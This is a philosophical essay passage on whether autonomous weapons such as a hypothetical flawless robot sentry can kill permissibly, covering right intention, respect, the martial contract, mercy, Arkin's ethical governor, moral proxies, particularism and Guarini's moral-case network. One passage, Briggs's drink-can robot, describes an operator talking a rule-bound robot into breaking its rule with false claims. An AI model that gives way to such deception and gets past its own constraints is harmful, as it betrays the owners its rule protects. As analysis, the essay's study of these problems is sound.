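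Purves and colleagues expect most people to find something wrong with sending either man to war, although neither of them kills anyone he is not allowed to kill. They explain this by arguing that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must make them for the right reasons. Just war theory has traditionally required a right intention from those who start a war. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to everyone who fights in it, and find support in Augustine, Aquinas and the philosopher Thomas Nagel. They also point out that people judge police officers' conduct partly by their intentions, even when the officers are on duty.

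They argue that a robot is like the sociopath. On the leading accounts, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, or at least an attitude of counting something as a reason, and they think machines have neither. Miller and Semler disagree about whether a machine without feelings could have such states, but an official can assume that today's robots do not have them.

Purves and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion than the soldier cases suggest. They claim that there is always a strong reason against using autonomous weapons to make life-and-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if robots made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The flawless sentry is therefore close to the best case for making an exception.

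Landmines illustrate this weighing. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, without choosing anyone. An autonomous mine that could tell soldiers from civilians and explode only under soldiers would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept the odd result that the autonomous mine faces a serious objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one. But they add that it would be much better at discrimination, which has to count in the final judgement. People living beside a minefield would almost certainly prefer the autonomous mines. If they would be right to do so, the objection matters little compared with innocent lives.

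Driverless cars are a harder case because they too can make decisions that kill people. As Dombrovszki (2021) explains in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Purves and colleagues answer that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that a car will rarely face a decision about who lives, whereas a weapon will face such decisions all the time. If these answers fail, Purves and colleagues are willing to apply the objection to cars as well. Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the non-combatants whom each machine kills by accident. But the objection also concerns the reasons behind legitimate killings, so the comparison should not leave them out.

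Dombrovszki is more convincing on the chain of command. Armies hold commanders responsible for much of what their soldiers do, so it may be enough if the commander has the right intention. Militaries want robots without moral sense because such robots will follow directions precisely, so the resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate. Purves and colleagues could answer that a soldier still decides about the particular person in front of him, and that with a robot nobody decides this for a moral reason. But suppose the commander had the sentry programmed to spare the wounded because it is wrong to kill them. Then a moral reason explains why a particular wounded man survives, although it is the commander's reason and not the robot's.

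Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had made the original argument, concede that a robot that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so it will never kill out of racism, as a soldier might. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern for motives would favour replacing them with robots.

Jenkins also co-wrote a 2017 chapter, *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, that is hard to reconcile with the sociopath comparison. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a database of philosophers' work, moral requirements of this kind apply only to moral agents, and robots are probably not agents. In that case, the robot is not subject to the standard that the sociopath fails to meet. Only the people who deploy the robot can do wrong, and the question becomes what they owe its targets.

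Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to refute the whole approach with an imaginary war. Two nations agree to settle a dispute by having their robots fight in an area without people. Nobody dies and both sides accept the result. Madock argues that this war must be permissible, but that the right-reasons objection would forbid it because the robots still act for no moral reasons, and that objections about respect would forbid it too. Madock infers that these objections concern a regrettable feature of robots rather than what makes war wrong, which is death and suffering.

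The example does not show this, because Purves and colleagues require right reasons for decisions about life and death, and a robot that destroys another robot makes no such decision. Better results can also outweigh their objection to using robots, and a war without deaths is about as good a result as a war could have. Madock's argument works against anyone who thinks that autonomous weapons are wrong whatever they attack, but few critics need to make that claim.

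### The moral room

The sociopath lacks more than a motive, and the philosopher Eggert (2023) uses a thought experiment to explain more fully what is missing. John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by looking up the replies in a rulebook. In the "moral room", a version Eggert takes from Mahi Hardalupas, the messages describe moral problems and the rulebook gives the decisions to send out. A weapon might similarly act as though it knew that civilians have a right not to be harmed.

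Eggert finds this unsatisfying, because complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires while knowing what else one could have done. The person in the room lacks what she calls moral receptiveness, which has three components:

- **Perception:** the capacity to perceive moral features as such.
- **Reasoning:** the capacity to weigh moral considerations against one another, to justify the trade-offs, and to work out what to do in situations unlike any met before.
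- **Concern:** the desire to get moral decisions right, and scruples about possibly getting them wrong.

The reasoning component includes seeing why cases that look alike can differ morally. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Both actions kill one person to save five, so telling them apart requires seeing some other difference, such as whether the person is killed as a means or as a side effect. Eggert doubts that programmers could write such distinctions into code or that a machine could learn them from examples.

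This is a good reason to doubt that a flawless robot is possible, but it does not count against the sentry, which is assumed to give the right answer even in new and difficult cases. Perceiving and reasoning about moral features are valuable largely because they lead to right answers, and the sentry reaches those answers anyway. The value of concern depends less on reaching right answers. Eggert thinks some decisions should be difficult. When every option sacrifices someone, a person who chooses correctly without being troubled has missed something real.

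Eggert thinks that people's interest in having a decision made by someone who understands what is at stake might be decisive in criminal sentencing, though it is no reason to keep people sorting recycling. She does not give a full list of the cases where this interest matters, but thinks the most important are probably judgements about what is right or just, and decisions that sacrifice innocent people for a greater good.

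On that basis, the two robots differ. The sentry at an abandoned trench would rarely have to sacrifice innocent people. A weapon that decides to destroy a headquarters when doing so will kill two civilians does sacrifice innocent people, even if the decision is correct. The patrol robot would often have to judge what is just, for example when deciding whether to use force on a man who is ill and frightened.

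Eggert's point depends on whether caring about what is right has value in itself, and she makes it only conditionally. If scruples matter only because they make people careful, a machine that is always right doesn't need them. Her point has some merit, because the family of a bystander who died in a justified attack may reasonably want somebody to have hesitated. But they would surely have preferred the bystander to live, and a commander can regret the death even if the weapon cannot.

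### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's argument relies on Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which holds that people must treat one another as persons even when they are trying to kill each other. Whatever someone intentionally does to another person must be aimed at that person as a subject. A soldier who asks whether the man ahead is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges his humanity. Sparrow thinks that this relationship is missing when a robot decides to attack, and that in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

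Sparrow raises the main difficulty with this argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer. A robot that is not a moral agent may be only the means by which a commander kills, and the relationship would then hold between the commander and the people who die. The commander cannot know who they will be, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know either, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If those weapons allow the right kind of relationship, autonomous ones may as well.

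Leveringhaus makes a similar comparison with artillery. The programmer chooses to attack enemy combatants, and the machine makes only a "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. When an artillery crew fires a mortar shell at enemy positions, who dies depends on where people are standing. If this does not violate the dignity of the dead, it is unclear why a machine's micro-choice would. The comparison is not exact, because the sentry, unlike a mortar shell, has to judge whether someone is a combatant, but this difference harms nobody if the sentry always judges correctly.

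Skerker and colleagues also question Sparrow's reading of Nagel. They think Nagel was concerned with the person being attacked. On their reading, an attacker respects that person by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnic group or for being in the area. A sophisticated robot could draw that distinction as well as a person.

Sparrow also offers a version of the argument that works even if the robot is only a means of killing. Convention partly determines what counts as respectful treatment. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of what it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. According to Sparrow, most people already feel that having a robot kill someone treats that person like vermin, so a commander who does it anyway shows disrespect, just as one who mutilates corpses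 does. Defenders of these weapons say the victim dies in the same way whether a robot or a helicopter pilot fires the missile. Sparrow replies that if the robot is the means of killing, the means include the whole robot, not only the missile. Sparrow thinks this argument is enough to justify seeking a ban.

This version depends on what people feel, and there is little evidence of that. In the 2013 survey behind Sparrow's claim, 55 per cent of respondents opposed such weapons, but the survey did not include a question about their reasons. In a 2021 Human Rights Watch survey, about 61 per cent were opposed, and two-thirds of those said that machines should not be allowed to kill. That is roughly 40 per cent of all respondents, a large share but not enough to show a settled convention. Attitudes could also change as the weapons become familiar. Even a firm convention would have limits. If an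 army could end a siege without killing anyone, it would have good reason to do so even if its enemies found the method insulting.

### Whether the killer must be able to feel

Many critics express the same unease in terms of dignity. On Lim's reconstruction, they argue that a robot has no emotions, and that whoever kills without any emotion does not grasp the gravity of taking a life and so kills disrespectfully. Because killing someone disrespectfully is wrong, they conclude that it is wrong for a robot to kill anyone.

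Lim gives four replies. The first, from Dieter Birnbacher, is that victims do not care whether a person or a machine drops the bomb. Lim is rightly not fully persuaded. In *The Truman Show*, Truman does not know that his whole life is a television programme, but the programme still humiliates him. The second reply is that human soldiers often fail the same test. Some have little capacity for the relevant emotions, and hardly anyone has time to feel them in the middle of a battle. Taken strictly, the argument would forbid most killing by soldiers too. The third reply is that emotions can themselves lead to disrespectful killing. In 2007, an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people, and Lim cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's suggestion that the gunner's emotional state affected what he saw. The last reply is that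 machines might one day have emotions, but this does not help in judging a robot that has none.

The strongest objection to requiring moral recognition of robots is that human soldiers may act without it too. Leveringhaus supports this comparison with NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which pilots released bombs from 15,000 feet at people they never saw. It is hard to believe that the pilots were thinking mainly about the value of those people's lives. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges the broader set of arguments that combatants need such human qualities, including the claim that anyone who uses lethal force must be able to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice.

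Critics can instead require only that the killer be able to understand what killing means, whether or not he thinks about it at the time. This requirement would rule out robots but not bomber pilots. Critics would still have to explain why a capacity the killer does not use should matter to the person he kills.

### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues begin their explanation with why soldiers may kill each other at all. Ordinarily, everyone has a claim against being attacked. But people also have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and they do this partly by giving up some of their claims. A tourist, for example, gives up the claim not to be ordered about by the local police, so officers who follow the rules do not wrong her. Soldiers similarly give up their claim against being targeted by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and in return they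 gain permission to target those soldiers. Soldiers don't sign an actual agreement, but Skerker and colleagues model them as having agreed because the arrangement lets both sides defend their countries while sparing everyone needless violence. They call this arrangement the martial contract.

Skerker and colleagues argue that only someone who can have duties can receive such a permission, because its holder must judge whether to use it, and that takes an understanding of other people's claims. Nobody waives rights in favour of a toaster, a dog or a small child. They think that even a sociopath values his own life, whereas a robot has no life to lose and no projects that matter to it, and so cannot understand the value of human life.

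An officer also cannot pass the permission to kill on to a robot, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's private papers may not send them to another firm. The enemy never gave the robot permission to kill, so all of an autonomous weapon's targets are illegitimate, even those whom a human soldier could rightly have shot. An unused capacity matters for the same reason, since the bomber pilot who feels nothing is still the kind of being with whom others can have a contract.

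The objection does not apply to guns and missiles because the soldier who fires them chooses the target. Much of the argument depends on this distinction, which is open to attack. Michael Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders from the people who designed it. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have no contract with weapon designers, since otherwise the enemy could rightly kill a retired engineer for an aircraft he helped design 30 years earlier. But this does not rule out a contract with the officer who uses the weapon, which is the more natural suggestion.

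Skerker and colleagues reject that suggestion only for sophisticated robots. They grant that an unsophisticated robot is merely a means, so an officer who uses one does not delegate the killing to anyone. The contract objection therefore does not apply to a crude robot that shoots the wrong people, though other objections do, but it would apply if the robot were made sophisticated enough. They do not say how sophisticated a robot must be before it stops being a tool. An official could reasonably regard a sentry that follows fixed proxies, however reliable, as a complicated means of defending a position.

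Skerker and colleagues face a further problem if the robot is flawless. Something that obeys all the moral rules of war might have to be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could give it permission after all. They reply that a robot could lack moral judgement and still match soldiers overall by making fewer factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and fewer practical ones, such as reacting too late. This works for a robot that is only as good as a soldier, but a flawless robot would have to get the moral answers right too, either from something like the rulebook in the moral room or by understanding them. Madock points out that a robot with human-level moral reasoning would deserve the same consideration as a human soldier, so there would be little point in sending it to die in a soldier's place.

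The idea of a modelled agreement could also support the use of robots. If soldiers count as accepting the rules of war because the rules benefit both sides, they might also count as accepting robots that never shoot anyone who is surrendering or wounded. Skerker and colleagues would say that soldiers cannot give permission to a thing that has no duties, however beneficial that would be. But soldiers could give the permission to the officer instead, on condition that the robot is at least as good as a person at distinguishing who may be attacked.

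The argument also depends on the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill, which many just war theorists reject. Skerker and colleagues do not defend this view at length, and they set aside the question of conscripts. They mainly want to explain why many people find robots killing people grotesque, and one of the three does not find death by robot worse than death by terrorist. On the rival view, people become liable to attack through their own conduct, such as taking part in an unjust attack. Someone liable for that reason has no claim left to give up, and it matters less who or what stops him. The same is true of a man police find about to stab a stranger.

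### The chance of mercy

A robot that never attacks the wrong person will still attack every legitimate target it is ordered to attack. Leveringhaus points out that human soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders, out of pity or for other reasons. Someone who has the right to kill an enemy may still do better not to. An autonomous weapon removes the possibility of holding back, because nobody can change their mind once it has selected a target.

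Leveringhaus claims only that something of value is lost when a robot kills an enemy combatant whom a human might have spared. For example, a flawless robot sentry at a quiet trench would shoot a lone enemy soldier whom a human guard might let walk away. Since the soldier has no right to be spared, Leveringhaus does not claim that the robot wrongs him. He argues that the gains from using robots must be large enough to justify the loss, as they could be if robots saved enough lives. This objection is more modest than those about respect and contracts, but it also assumes less. It requires only the view that killing is often worth avoiding even when it is allowed, and does not depend on any view about machine consciousness or what makes soldiers liable to attack.

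### Which objections survive a perfect record

A perfect record would answer Sparrow's complaint about robots that merely beat an average, and Eggert's doubts about new situations. It would also remove much of the worry that nobody would be responsible for a robot's crimes. Skerker and colleagues say it is mysterious why it should matter that nobody could be blamed for a mistake that never happens. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, go further and deny that responsibility is the crucial question even for robots that make mistakes. They defend such weapons within just war theory, without relying on the total number of lives saved.

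Even if a robot behaved correctly, five objections would remain: that it does not act for the right reasons, that it has no scruples, that using it violates shared ideas of respect, that its targets never gave it permission to kill them, and that it cannot show mercy. The dignity argument is sound only as a version of these objections, because requiring killers to actually feel something would rule out many soldiers.

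None of the five objections is a convincing reason to refuse a robot sentry that would spare many people whom human guards would kill. Leveringhaus accepts that saving lives can outweigh his objections, as do Purves and colleagues, and Eggert's applies mainly to decisions the sentry would seldom make. Sparrow's depends on people's attitudes, which are divided and may change. The contract objection would be the most serious if it were sound, because it implies that the robot wrongs every person it kills, but it rests on a disputed theory of war and an unclear line between a tool and an agent. Those who proposed it take no position on whether it outweighs better results. If the robot only matched human guards, the surviving objections could reasonably be enough to reject it. They are stronger against the patrol robot, which would have to make judgements about justice every day.

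## Replacing a moral property with features a machine can detect

Any real robot sentry would have to work without recognising innocence or surrender, so its designers have to find non-moral proxies that a machine can detect. They can write these proxies into a rule or let the machine learn them from examples. Researchers have tried both, and philosophers disagree about whether either could work in principle.

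### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin made the best-known attempt to write the rules down. By 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had built a prototype "ethical governor" with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept an engine running within safe limits. The prototype controlled only a simulated drone. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it could block the attack.

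The governor worked from a list of constraints, each of which forbade or required an attack under certain conditions. Each constraint had a plain-English description for the operator and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property applied when the drone had identified a target and the target was near a cultural landmark. The governor kept constraints from the laws of war in permanent memory and constraints for a particular mission in temporary memory. In the full design, two people had to approve any change to the permanent ones.

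The governor did nothing until humans had authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. After that, it took each proposed attack through five steps:

1. It checked how certain the drone's sensors were about what the target was. If the certainty fell below a threshold that people had set before the mission, the drone could not fire.
2. It turned the sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is in the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
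3. It compared these statements with every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applied, it blocked the attack.
4. It looked for an obligation that applied, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If it found none, it blocked the attack even though nothing forbade it.
5. It looked for a way of attacking that kept the expected damage within a limit. If there was none, it blocked the attack.

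The drone could therefore fire only when nothing forbade the attack and something required it. If an enemy soldier surrendered or was wounded after the drone had identified him, it reclassified him as a non-combatant and called friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The governor considered expected collateral damage at the fifth step. It started with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tried one release point after another, discarding any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining point it estimated the casualties and the damage to buildings, and it kept the point with the lowest total. The limit on this total depended on the military necessity of destroying the target, rated from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage at level 1, up to a low amount at level 2, up to a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and up to a high amount at level 5. If the total was over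 the limit, it tried a less effective weapon, and if it ran out of weapons, it blocked the attack.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were inside the permitted attack zone, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The drone had an order to attack convoys, and the researchers had set military necessity at 2. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would leave both buildings undamaged, and it allowed the attack although someone in the taxi might die.

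Both results look sensible, but people had made the moral judgements beforehand, deciding that a cemetery is a landmark and that a possible death in a taxi counts as low damage. Arkin and colleagues said that the limits in their table were purely hypothetical. The rule that saved the mourners depended on where they were standing, so it would not have applied if they had buried their comrade in an open field.

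The governor also relied on the sensors to identify combatants. Its designers openly assumed that sensors would one day identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle. The prototype therefore showed that a computer can apply written rules of war to labelled facts, but not that it can label those facts correctly.

The army does not seem to have done much with it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he received little or no feedback after handing in the project. He did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the design, though the department was still talking to him. The design also included a "responsibility advisor", which would tell the operator why the robot was refusing to attack and require two people to sign before the robot used its weapon anyway. Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

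### The uniform-and-weapon rule

Miller attacks the step that Arkin took for granted, which is turning a moral rule into physical terms. In Miller's example, a programmer might turn "do not intentionally kill innocent people" into a rule against firing at any biped who is not carrying a weapon or is not wearing a certain uniform. In effect, this rule allows fire only at a person who both carries a weapon and wears the enemy uniform.

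In the December 2024 article, Miller repeats this rule but then changes the correlation slightly, describing an innocent civilian as a biped with no blue uniform and no rifle. A robot that spared only such people could fire at anyone with either a blue uniform or a rifle. The two versions treat the following people very differently.

| Person approaching the sentry | Liable to attack? | Fire only if armed and in uniform | Fire if armed or in uniform |
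|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy rifleman in uniform | Yes | Correctly allows fire | Correctly allows fire |
| Fighter in plain clothes with a rifle | Yes | Spares a fighter | Correctly allows fire |
| Enemy soldier in uniform who has left his rifle behind | Yes | Spares a fighter | Correctly allows fire |
| Armed medic in uniform | No | Endangers a protected person | Endangers a protected person |
| Soldier surrendering with his rifle still in his hand | No | Endangers a protected person | Endangers a protected person |
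| Civilian with a hunting gun | No | Correctly forbids fire | Endangers a protected person |

The laws of war let medics carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so an armed medic in uniform has both of the features that the stricter version requires. The surrendering soldier has them too, because he was a legitimate target a minute ago and is still wearing and carrying the same things. A rule based only on what people wear and carry can't be used to detect that his intentions have changed.

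The stricter version protects the hunter only if the sentry can tell hunting clothes from a uniform. Many hunters wear camouflage. If the sentry mistakes a hunter's camouflage jacket for an enemy uniform, it will detect both features and the hunter will lose that protection.

If the sentry spares the fighter in plain clothes, he may go on to kill the soldiers it is guarding, though a human guard may still have time to stop him. The errors about the medic and the surrendering soldier are false positives, and nobody can reverse them once the sentry has fired. This is a reason to prefer the stricter version wherever civilians carry guns. The table does not show how often either version would go wrong, because that depends on who approaches the sentry and has to be measured in use.

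### What exceptions cost

A programmer could repair the stricter version by adding exceptions. She might forbid the robot to fire at anyone wearing a red cross armband, to protect medics, or at anyone with raised hands, to protect soldiers who are surrendering. The man still holding his rifle may lift it over his head with one hand, so she also has to describe how people hold a rifle when they are giving it up. A wounded soldier may be unable to lift his arms at all, so she needs another clause for him.

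Each of these clauses forbids fire, so it can only remove people from the list of targets. However, attackers can exploit it. For example, an enemy who learns about the armband clause can put on an armband and walk up to the trench. The sentry would not fire at him, even though his use of the armband is a war crime.

To target fighters in plain clothes, the robot sentry needs a rule that permits it to fire on them. Each such rule also makes other people targets, so it needs its own prohibitions to make it safe. Suppose the programmer lets the sentry shoot anyone out of uniform who is firing a gun. The hunter then becomes a target whenever he shoots at a duck. The programmer can restrict the rule to people firing towards the trench, but the hunter is still a target if he shoots at a duck that flies between him and the trench.

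The number of cases also doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. The repaired rule uses at least six features (weapon, uniform, armband, raised hands, wound, firing), which give at least 64 combinations, and twenty would give more than a million. A short rule can cover many combinations if each feature always means the same thing, but here what each feature means depends on the others. For example, a medic who joins an assault loses protection, while one who fires at looters to defend patients keeps it.

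*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, points out that because a machine is expected to follow its rules strictly, each rule must include every exception and becomes extremely long. Rules can also conflict, and it is hard to decide which should take priority. A programmer could add higher-level rules to settle the conflicts, but Miller thinks this only moves the problem up a level.

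A long set of rules is not much of an obstacle to a computer. Tax software applies thousands of rules, with exceptions to the exceptions. But the taxpayer enters the facts, such as what she earned and how many children she has, while a robot sentry has to determine for itself whether the man in front of it is surrendering.

### The facts that go into the rule

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the computer scientist Gordon Briggs writes that machine ethics researchers had concentrated on getting machines to choose correctly once somebody had described the moral problem to them. He argues that even a perfect moral reasoner would go wrong if the robot gave it the wrong facts.

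To isolate the problem, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of drink cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator owns every tower in the room except a red one. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because nobody has taught it that going straight will knock them over.

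After the designers fix this, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green. The robot accepts this and knocks the tower down. The designers then make it rely on its own sensors over what people say, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the red tower, which no sensor can check. They then make the robot disregard everything an operator says once he has given a forbidden order. This stops the dishonest operator, but it makes the robot useless to honest people who forgot which tower was which, because it disregards their explanations too.

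The rule about the cans was correct throughout, and the robot applied it correctly. The robot failed because it could not tell who owned a tower by looking at it. A robot similarly cannot tell whether a man has given up fighting by looking at his rifle, and he may have much stronger reasons than Briggs's operator to deceive it. Briggs thinks the robot would need to model what people believe and intend. He sees no reason in principle why engineers could not achieve this, but he says it may be far off.

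### Correlation without a definition

These difficulties are practical. Miller's deeper reason for doubting proxies is that moral properties cannot be reduced to physical ones. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a machine can often detect a property that nobody can define in physical terms.

A banknote's value, for example, is not a physical property, since an identical piece of paper would be worthless if no central bank had issued it. A ticket machine has no concept of money, but it accepts genuine notes almost every time by checking their size, ink and security features. These checks work because the bank prints all its notes alike and the police pursue forgers, which keeps the physical features a reliable sign of value.

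Armies do something similar when they put their soldiers in uniform. Miller accepts that conventions and laws create reliable correlations, giving driving on the left as another example, but adds that people usually know about these correlations already, so nobody needs artificial intelligence to discover them. That is true, but it does not count against a robot that uses them. A commander can check a rule about uniforms much more easily than a pattern that only the machine has found.

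Miller's more serious point is that it may take moral recognition to tell whether people are complying with a norm. A white flag is a conventional sign that a camera can detect, but whether the man holding it is honouring the convention depends on his good faith, which human soldiers can also misjudge.

The fact that a moral property can't be reduced to detectable features therefore doesn't settle how reliably those features indicate it. It matters more whether people have a reason to keep the features accurate. Regular soldiers have a reason to be identifiable as soldiers, because fighters who disguise themselves as civilians can lose the right to be treated as prisoners of war. Spies, like forgers, have a reason to make the features misleading.

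### What supervenience guarantees

Supervenience appears to provide more than a correlation between moral and non-moral properties. Let N be the complete non-moral description of a situation, including its history and what everyone in it intends, and let M be its moral status. If two situations with the same N can never differ in M, then M = f(N) for some function f. In principle, someone could write f out as an enormous, error-free table, with the non-moral description of every possible situation in one column and "permissible" or "impermissible" in the other.

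The philosopher Frank Jackson argues that if a moral property and a non-moral one can never occur without each other, they are the same property. If he is right, irreducibility is false, at least as a claim about the properties themselves. This would still not help the sentry, because nobody could finish the table, and to fill in the second column someone would already have to know the right answer in every case.

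The sentry's sensor readings also record only a small part of N. A man who is surrendering and a man who is pretending to can produce identical readings, although the first is protected and the second is about to throw a grenade. Supervenience guarantees some non-moral difference between them, but that difference is in their intentions, which the camera cannot record. No function of the readings can therefore give the right answer for both men, and the sentry can at best estimate the probability that such a man is a legitimate target.

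Human guards cannot see intentions either, but they know much more about the situation, such as what the man shouted and why his unit might want to surrender. A robot with more information would also estimate intentions better. This suggests that designers should worry less about whether a perfect proxy exists and more about what information the robot cannot get from its position.

### Whether the pattern has a shape

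If the cases in the table follow a pattern, a machine that learns from examples can work out the rest from a sample, as someone who has seen a few hundred chairs can recognise a new one. Moral cases may not follow such a pattern. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that the things a moral term applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, an idea philosophers call shapelessness.

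The acts that people call cruel might include a beating, a joke at a funeral, a withheld letter and a week of silence. People who understand cruelty can see why these belong together and can add new examples. McDowell argues that someone who did not share, or at least understand, the concerns behind the word might be unable to continue the list, however many examples they had seen. Such a person would see only the physical features of each case, such as a blow or a quiet house. A robot that works from physical features seems to be in the same position.

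McDowell claims only that a moral property need not have a shape visible from outside moral practice, so some may have one. His claim also covers moral terms in all their uses, whereas the sentry works in one place. Liability to attack may have no physical shape across all wars but still have a fairly clear one in front of an abandoned trench, where nearly everyone who is liable wears the same uniform and carries a rifle. The law has also deliberately given some of its categories visible markers, such as the red cross emblem. The patrol robot has far fewer such markers to use, because people who are about to commit a crime do not wear them.

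Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, goes further than McDowell. Particularism is the view that moral judgement does not need principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as its forefather, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". Dancy believes that moral questions have right answers, but that how a feature counts depends on the rest of the case. *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism* illustrates this with a promise to give a friend a lift. The promise is normally a reason to give the lift, but not if the friend is planning a terrorist attack on a shopping centre.

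The sentry would have the same problem. A rifle in someone's hands normally counts in favour of firing. But a soldier who lifts his rifle over his head by the barrel is using it to show that he is surrendering, so it counts against firing. A programmer could change the description to holding a rifle ready to use, but Dancy would expect exceptions to this description too.

Defenders of principles can add exceptions to a principle, so that "killing is wrong" becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that particularists are not satisfied even when the amended principle gives the right answer. They think the killing is right because of features of the particular case, such as the dead man having been an aggressor, and not because of the principle. This disagreement makes little difference to an engineer, who only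 needs the rule to give the right answer in each case.

Some principles have no exceptions. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then murder is always wrong, but *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that this is trivially true and that particularists can accept it. "Never attack anyone who is not liable to attack" is also trivially true, and it is useless to a robot that cannot tell who is liable. To help the sentry, a rule must describe people by features the sentry can detect, and those are the rules particularists dispute.

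Philosophers who believe in moral principles can share particularists' doubts about codifying morality, and so doubt that a machine could apply those principles mechanically. John Stuart Mill based ethics on a single principle, the promotion of happiness, but held that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks that right acts are those permitted by the best set of rules, accepts that seeing whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation.

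### The reply from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words such as "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples. They then apply them to new cases, and other speakers can usually see what they mean. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must therefore be a pattern in the non-moral features of the examples, since otherwise a learner would have nothing to pick up.

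This is a good argument against the view that moral cases have nothing in common. McDowell could answer that children pick up the pattern because they already share human concerns, such as a dislike of pain and a wish for company. Jackson and colleagues could reply that these concerns are themselves non-moral facts about people, so a pattern that involves them is still non-moral. But a learner without those concerns might need far more examples to find the pattern, or might learn a different one that fits the same examples.

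On this argument, moral terms probably follow a pattern that a learner can find, although perhaps nobody can state it. Most people can tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical without being able to give the rule. If moral judgement is similar, writing rules for the sentry is the wrong method, and training it on examples might work better. But the argument does not show that a robot could find the pattern in the readings of one camera.

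### Guarini's neural network

Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged Dancy to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. He suggested that artificial neural networks might provide the explanation, because nobody has to give a network a moral rule. The philosopher Marcello Guarini ran an early test of this idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He concluded that a network might be able to classify non-trivial moral cases, but that getting it to reclassify them was more problematic.

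Wallach (2007) recounts in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that Guarini trained a network on 22 short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing the other to die. For example, the case in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved was labelled permissible, but the case in which he kills her and makes a lot of money was not. The network was then relatively good at sorting 38 more cases.

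The network could also become biased against men or women unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same permissible and impermissible things. It would then be using gender as a proxy that worked on the training cases but had nothing to do with right and wrong. Nor could the network derive a principle from its classifications or give a reason for them. According to Wallach, Guarini thought that more fully developed moral machines would need this ability.

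Guarini later described a larger version, the Moral Case Classifier. Its inputs represented Jack and Jill, the two actions, six motives and eight consequences. It received a case one phrase at a time, and 24 "context units" stored the results so far. A single output unit gave the verdict, which Guarini trained it to output as 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones. It learned much faster when Guarini also gave it the right answer for each part of a case as it came in, instead of only at the end, and some networks could learn the task only this way.

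In the most recent simulations that Guarini reports there, the classifier had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Guarini then examined the pattern of activity that each case produced across the classifier's 24 hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output. Each pattern is a point in a 24-dimensional space, and permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the points varied most. The network was given no information about which cases resembled each other. It learned similarities as a by-product of learning the verdicts, which gives some support to the idea that examples alone can teach a pattern.

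The similarities between cases sometimes revealed more than the classifier's verdicts. Guarini had trained it to classify allowing someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same reason as impermissible. It classified one such killing as impermissible, but by one measure of distance the case was closer to the permissible group. People sometimes change their minds after noticing a resemblance like this, so the measure might help explain how they reclassify cases, although the network itself did not reclassify this one.

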